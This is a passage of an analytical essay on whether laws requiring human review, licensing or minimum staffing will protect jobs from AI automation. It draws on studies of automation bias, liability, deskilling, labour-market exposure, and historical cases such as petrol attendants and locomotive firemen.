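*Artificial Intelligence Suppression as a Strategy to Mitigate Artificial Intelligence Automation Bias* (Wang et al., 2023) measured automation bias in 40 clinicians who diagnosed torn knee ligaments on 200 MRI scans, each working both with and without AI help. The bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI help, and it affected experienced clinicians as well as beginners.

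Despite that percentage, the clinicians were more accurate overall with AI. Their average accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4%, so they misread fewer than 4 cases in 100, and automation bias explains fewer than 2 of those. But they were poor at catching the software's mistakes, which is the job that oversight laws give them. It was also a laboratory study of one injury, without the quotas of a claims department.

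Adding a person does not reliably produce the best result. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which people working with AI often did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. Most of the experiments in the largest synthesis predate today's leading models, and their results varied widely.

Crootof and colleagues accept much of this criticism but still see a use for human review. They want lawmakers to state what the person is for and then design the job around that purpose. A person who is there to catch errors needs time, training and information the software hasn't already filtered, while one who is there to show respect to someone losing their benefits needs to meet them and may not need to understand the model. Airport screening software, for example, inserts fictitious weapons into X-ray images, which keeps staff alert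 and reveals who has stopped looking. An insurer could similarly plant wrongly refused claims among those its staff review. Designing review jobs properly around their purpose would create more paid work per case than most current laws require.

A company may also want a human involved so that someone else takes the blame when the system fails. Madeleine Elish's 2019 paper *Moral Crumple Zones* describes how blame for an automated system's failure can fall on the nearest human operator, who had little control over it. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, and the operator similarly protects the system and its maker by absorbing the blame. After an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors decided that the company wasn't criminally liable. The safety driver was later charged and pleaded guilty to endangerment.

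A person kept on to take the blame has a job, though an unpleasant one, and a company needs few such people if each can answer for thousands of decisions. AB 2575, a 2026 California bill that Khan describes, proposed to protect healthcare workers from liability when an AI system causes harm. That would be fairer to the workers, but employers who keep clinicians mainly to carry liability would have less reason to employ them.

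## Will the protections hold or erode?

A legal protection can fail in two ways. Legislators or judges can remove it, for example by letting airlines fly with one pilot. Or the rule can stay in force while the paid work under it shrinks, as when one accountant signs ten times as many accounts. Repeal means a public fight, which organised workers often win, but the work can shrink without a vote. Most of the reasons for expecting protections to last explain only why repeal is difficult.

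### Who defends the rules

Professions often help to write and enforce their own rules. Rebecca Haw Allensworth, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, told Marketplace in 2025 that licensing boards consist mostly of members of the profession, who are experts in their field but not in the effects of regulating it. She had watched Tennessee's board for alarm installers pursue a programmer who sold face-recognition software to schools and hospitals, because it considered his work close enough to installing alarms. Getting a licence would have taken him months, and competitors caught up in the meantime.

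Licensing boards don't always succeed in keeping restrictions in place. In 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled against a North Carolina board, controlled by practising dentists, that had driven non-dentists out of teeth whitening. Such boards are exempt from antitrust law only if the state actively supervises them. Medical boards resisted telemedicine for years and then gave way during the COVID pandemic, although a doctor generally still needs a licence in the patient's state. Allensworth expects generative AI to force a similar change on lawyers after some resistance. Much of today's legal practice would no longer require a licence, but lawyers would keep their monopoly on the rest.

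Unions add political support for these protections. In August 2026, California's legislature approved a bill that would stop employers from relying solely on AI to fire or discipline workers (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026*, 2026).

The public is also sympathetic, at least in general terms. Edward Timmons and Clay Routledge of the Archbridge Institute, who want less licensing, cite Reuters/Ipsos polling in which 71% of Americans worried that AI would put too many people out of work permanently. In another poll, 61% wanted the government to regulate AI to ensure economic stability, with majorities in both parties. But people can want regulation without wanting to pay for a human. In a more relevant Pew survey from December 2022, 60% of American adults said they would be uncomfortable if their own doctor relied on AI. AI was much weaker then,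 so opinions may have changed. And if patients insist on human doctors, hospitals have a commercial reason to employ them even without a law.

Institutions also tend to change slowly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects on society. If they are right, many protections could last for years. But they also criticise people who treat today's professions as fixed, and they give bans on AI legal advice as an example of standing in the way of progress. Even in a slow transition, protections that last until a 55-year-old pharmacist retires might not last for a pharmacy student's whole career.

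### Someone to sue, someone to judge

Another reason to keep a person in the job is that someone must be legally responsible. The International Center for Law & Economics' *The Hype Cycle Meets Malpractice Law*, published in April 2026, disputes a prediction that AI will wipe out half of entry-level jobs in law, consulting and finance, citing an "institutional chasm" between performing a job's tasks and eliminating the job. Malpractice law helps create that gap. According to an expert quoted by Physicians Practice (2026), doctors carry most of the legal risk when AI contributes to an injury, because they sign the record and make the clinical decision. A hospital that removed the doctor would lose the person who now bears much of that risk.

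But an injured patient mainly needs a defendant who can pay, and that can be an organisation. Hospitals as well as doctors can be liable in AI-related cases (AJMC, 2026). In England, National Health Service trusts that use AI keep a non-delegable duty of care, meaning they remain responsible even if they hand the task to someone or something else, according to Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026). Professional discipline is harder to replace, because a regulator can end a negligent doctor's career but can't punish software in that way.

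Liability also protects some occupations better than others, because a client has to prove who caused the harm. In a comparison of occupations in *The Institutional Window* (2026), software scores well because version records and tests can trace a defect to its source. A service built on a personal relationship scores worst because even extensive paperwork seldom proves what caused the damage. Liability can also start to favour automation. Allensworth thinks it will soon be malpractice for a lawyer to be unable to use AI tools. If courts eventually decided that a careful provider would let the software decide, the threat of a lawsuit would give providers a reason to remove the person.

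For some roles, better performance by machines may not be enough to justify removing the protection. The law professors Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argued in 2019 that in a democracy the people who judge others should themselves be liable to judgment. A machine can't be in the defendant's position, however accurate its verdicts are. One reply is that a defendant also has an interest in a correct and consistent verdict, and might reasonably give up a human judge to get one. I doubt legislators will accept that reply for criminal trials soon.

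 Even so, legitimacy protects few jobs directly, since the United States has only some tens of thousands of judges.

Requiring judges to be human could protect more jobs if AI generates more disputes. *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) argues that opposing lawyers will use AI to produce more filings, just as they used digital documents to overwhelm each other with evidence. Judges would then take longer to decide cases or delegate more to assistants. Whether that creates jobs depends on whether legislatures fund more posts or allow software to do the assistants' work.

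### What wears the rules down

As AI gets cheaper, the human work required by law makes up a larger share of a service's cost. Suppose a service costs $100, of which $20 pays for a legally required human review. If AI cuts the other costs from $80 to $5, the review's share of the total rises from a fifth to four-fifths. Repealing the requirement would then cut the price by 80%, which gives businesses a strong reason to lobby for repeal. But customers would already be paying $25 instead of $100, so they may not care much about saving another $20.

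Safety can also be an argument against requiring humans. Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, proposes a right to demand AI, and a duty to use it, where it outperforms people. In some cases she would prohibit human intervention. She wants lawmakers to compare machines with the people who do the work now, on measures that include accuracy, access, explainability and how easy failures are to detect. She considers job losses a separate problem, to be addressed through retraining, taxes and social welfare.

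Lobel's best precedent is in aviation. Aircraft may fly with only 1,000 feet of vertical separation at high altitude if their instruments are accurate enough and the autopilot is on. The pilots are still in the cockpit, so they lost a task but kept their jobs. Her case for driverless vehicles is a greater threat to jobs. She cites an official figure that human error causes 94% of serious crashes, though that alone doesn't show how often a machine would crash. Kapoor and colleagues, writing two years later, describe self-driving cars as safer than human drivers. That evidence makes it hard to defend a law that keeps human drivers for safety.

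Customers can also ask a chatbot instead of a professional, as many already do. Businesses can move work to another jurisdiction unless it is tied to a place, as running a railway is. Shipowners have long registered vessels in countries such as Panama and Liberia, partly to escape crewing and labour rules at home. A law firm could similarly buy document analysis from a country with looser rules.

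Federal law could override state protections, although Congress has so far been reluctant. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal them. A draft bill released in June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would override state laws on AI model development, according to Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026). The bill might not override a law requiring a physician to review insurance refusals, because such a law regulates insurers rather than model development, but a broader bill could.

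People who stop practising may lose the skill that justified reserving the work for them. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a study of colonoscopy at several centres. After doctors began using AI, they found precancerous growths in 22.4% of the procedures they did without it, down from 28.4% before. The study was observational, so changes in effort or in the mix of patients could explain some of the drop.

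Gan and Gan also model why an employer might deliberately let staff lose skill. In their example, a better automated checker raises error detection from 86.8% to 99.3% while it works, so the organisation stops paying for routine practice. When the checker first fails, staff catch only 21.5% of errors, compared with 75% when the weaker checker fails, and it is too late for retraining to help.

Regulators can prevent the loss of skill by requiring practice, though such a rule would preserve skill much better than employment. An American nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts a quarter to keep an active licence. That is enough to support a backup role, but seven eight-hour shifts come to 56 hours a quarter, about an eighth of a full-time job at 1,700 hours a year.

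### Petrol attendants and locomotive firemen

New Jersey banned self-service petrol in 1949 and Oregon in 1951, both on safety grounds. Drivers in almost every other state later began pumping their own petrol without much trouble, yet both bans lasted for decades. Oregon first loosened its ban in rural areas. In 2023 it let stations in its more populous counties open up to half their pumps to self-service, but those stations must still provide an attendant and charge the same price at both kinds of pump. New Jersey's ban survived a repeal attempt in 2022, when a Rutgers-Eagleton poll found that 73% of residents preferred having someone else pump their petrol.

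Bans on self-service gasoline probably saved only a minority of gas station jobs. Emek Basker, Lucia Foster and Shawn Klimek studied American stations from 1977 to 1992 and estimated that self-service stations employed about a quarter fewer attendants per pump than full-service stations.

Firemen tended the fire and boiler on steam locomotives. Diesel locomotives have neither, but a 1937 agreement between the railways and the firemen's union kept firemen on most of them. "Full-crew" laws in some states also required larger crews. By the early 1960s the railways wanted to eliminate more than 30,000 firemen's jobs. Congress imposed arbitration in 1963 to prevent a strike, and the arbitrators allowed the railways to phase out up to 90% of firemen's jobs in freight and yard service, though long-serving firemen kept theirs. Voters repealed full-crew laws in California in 1964 and Washington in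 1966, but the Supreme Court upheld Arkansas's in 1968. In 1972 the union and the railways agreed to eliminate most of the remaining jobs as people left.

Rules that fix the number of workers can preserve jobs for decades after the technical need has gone. Protection for locomotive firemen ended gradually for those who already had the job, but abruptly for anyone hoping to get it. This also closed a route to promotion, because firemen commonly became locomotive engineers.

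AI may put laws that reserve jobs for humans under more pressure than earlier technologies did. New Jersey's ban on self-service petrol adds only a few cents to a gallon, and a motorist in the middle of the state can't easily avoid it. A client who replaces a lawyer with AI can save thousands of dollars and can do it from a phone. AI also keeps acquiring new skills, including those a displaced worker might retrain for, whereas diesel engines removed only one job. The rules in the petrol and diesel cases didn't leave employers free to reduce the work to a few seconds, so we can learn little from them about laws that merely require a human review.

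### Have protected occupations done better so far?

Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, come close to measuring legal protection, but their results don't isolate it. They had AI models split the tasks of nearly 900 occupations into smaller pieces and rate each piece on how much time AI could save, whether AI could complete it alone, and whether people keep an advantage. Each occupation's exposure to AI is the average of these three ratings, with human advantage counting against exposure.

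In the paper, "institutional authority" is one of four possible sources of human advantage, alongside physical skill, personal relationships and expert judgment. It covers legal requirements, such as an engineer stamping plans, and customs, such as a chief executive presenting earnings to shareholders. The main results don't separate it from the other three. Legal protection also lowers the exposure score, so some occupations are in the less exposed group because the law protects them. Comparing the two groups therefore can't show whether the protection saved jobs.

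The study does show where young workers have lost ground. Between early 2023 and early 2026, the number of workers under 30 fell by about 8% for each 12-point rise in exposure on a 100-point scale. Total employment in the more exposed occupations didn't change detectably. Setting these results beside the official licensing rates gives a rough comparison:

| Occupation group | Share with a licence | Average rise in exposure | Contribution to the decline among under-30s |
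|---|---|---|---|
| Office and administrative | 8.9% | 41 points | 42% |
| Computer and mathematical | 6.4% | 53 points | 2% |
| Legal | 59.8% | Close to 41 points | Reduces the estimated decline |
| Healthcare practitioners | 71.3% | The smallest rise | 12%, as a comparison group that held up |

Legal and office work became exposed to AI to a similar degree, and young people's employment held up in legal work, the more heavily licensed of the two, as one would expect if licences protected jobs. But exposure rose most in computer occupations, which have few licences and contributed almost nothing to the decline in young people's employment. Employment in sales and management also held up. Education may explain more of the pattern, since the losses fell mainly on young workers without degrees. Healthcare doesn't help test whether licences protect jobs, because AI's capabilities there rose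 so little.

The market for new American lawyers is still strong. In an article excerpted by TaxProf Blog, Notre Dame law professor Derek Muller describes escalating competition among firms for entry-level talent. Licensing might be helping, but so might rising demand for legal work. Firms don't legally need junior lawyers to do the research that AI can now do.

### Who pays

When the law requires a person to do a job, customers usually pay that person's wages through higher prices. If a gas station attendant costs $20 an hour and pumps 250 gallons in that hour, the requirement adds 8 cents to each gallon. Rich and poor motorists pay the same 8 cents, and the money goes to attendants whether or not they need it more than the motorists do.

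In law, the protections may do the most harm to people who go without help. Curl and colleagues report that more than 70% of defendants in American debt-collection suits lose by default because they never respond, although many of the suits are meritless. New York offers a tick-box response form, but one of the options is to invoke "laches", a doctrine about unreasonable delay. The non-profit Upsolve trained volunteers to explain the form and went to court to protect the volunteers from prosecution for unauthorised practice. It won an injunction, then lost it on appeal. Reserving this work for lawyers brings them little income if the defendants can't afford to hire them.

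AI could make licensed help cheaper without any change in the rules. A 2017 survey cited by Curl and colleagues found that lawyers did only 2.3 hours of billable work in an average eight-hour day and spent much of the rest finding clients, doing administrative work and collecting payment. If software took over those chores, a lawyer could serve more people and still be accountable to clients for the advice. The jobs most at risk would be those of support staff.

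Licences can also hurt workers whom AI displaces. Timmons and Routledge argue that anxious voters will ask for more regulation at a time when workers need more freedom to change occupations. A customer service worker who loses a job to AI gains nothing from a pharmacist's licence, has to pay the pharmacist's prices, and would need years of training to become a pharmacist.

In their 2022 paper *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, the economists Anton Korinek and Megan Juelfs expect that some "nostalgic" jobs could survive in the long run because customers want a human, even where machines are cheaper and better. If wages fell far enough, though, they would favor distributing income through benefits or wider ownership of capital, and letting people who produce little and dislike their jobs stop working first. A $20 benefit would give an attendant the same income as an hour of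 unnecessary work at $20 an hour, without taking up an hour of the attendant's life.

Korinek and Juelfs accept that work can provide purpose, social contact and political stability as well as pay, and that governments may have reason to encourage it for a time. In the long run they would rather find other ways to provide those things. But direct support has a political weakness that better design can't remove, because a legislature has to keep funding it and the recipients may have little bargaining power once nobody needs their labour. Under a staffing rule, customers pay the workers through prices, without a vote each year, which is one reason a union might reasonably prefer it.
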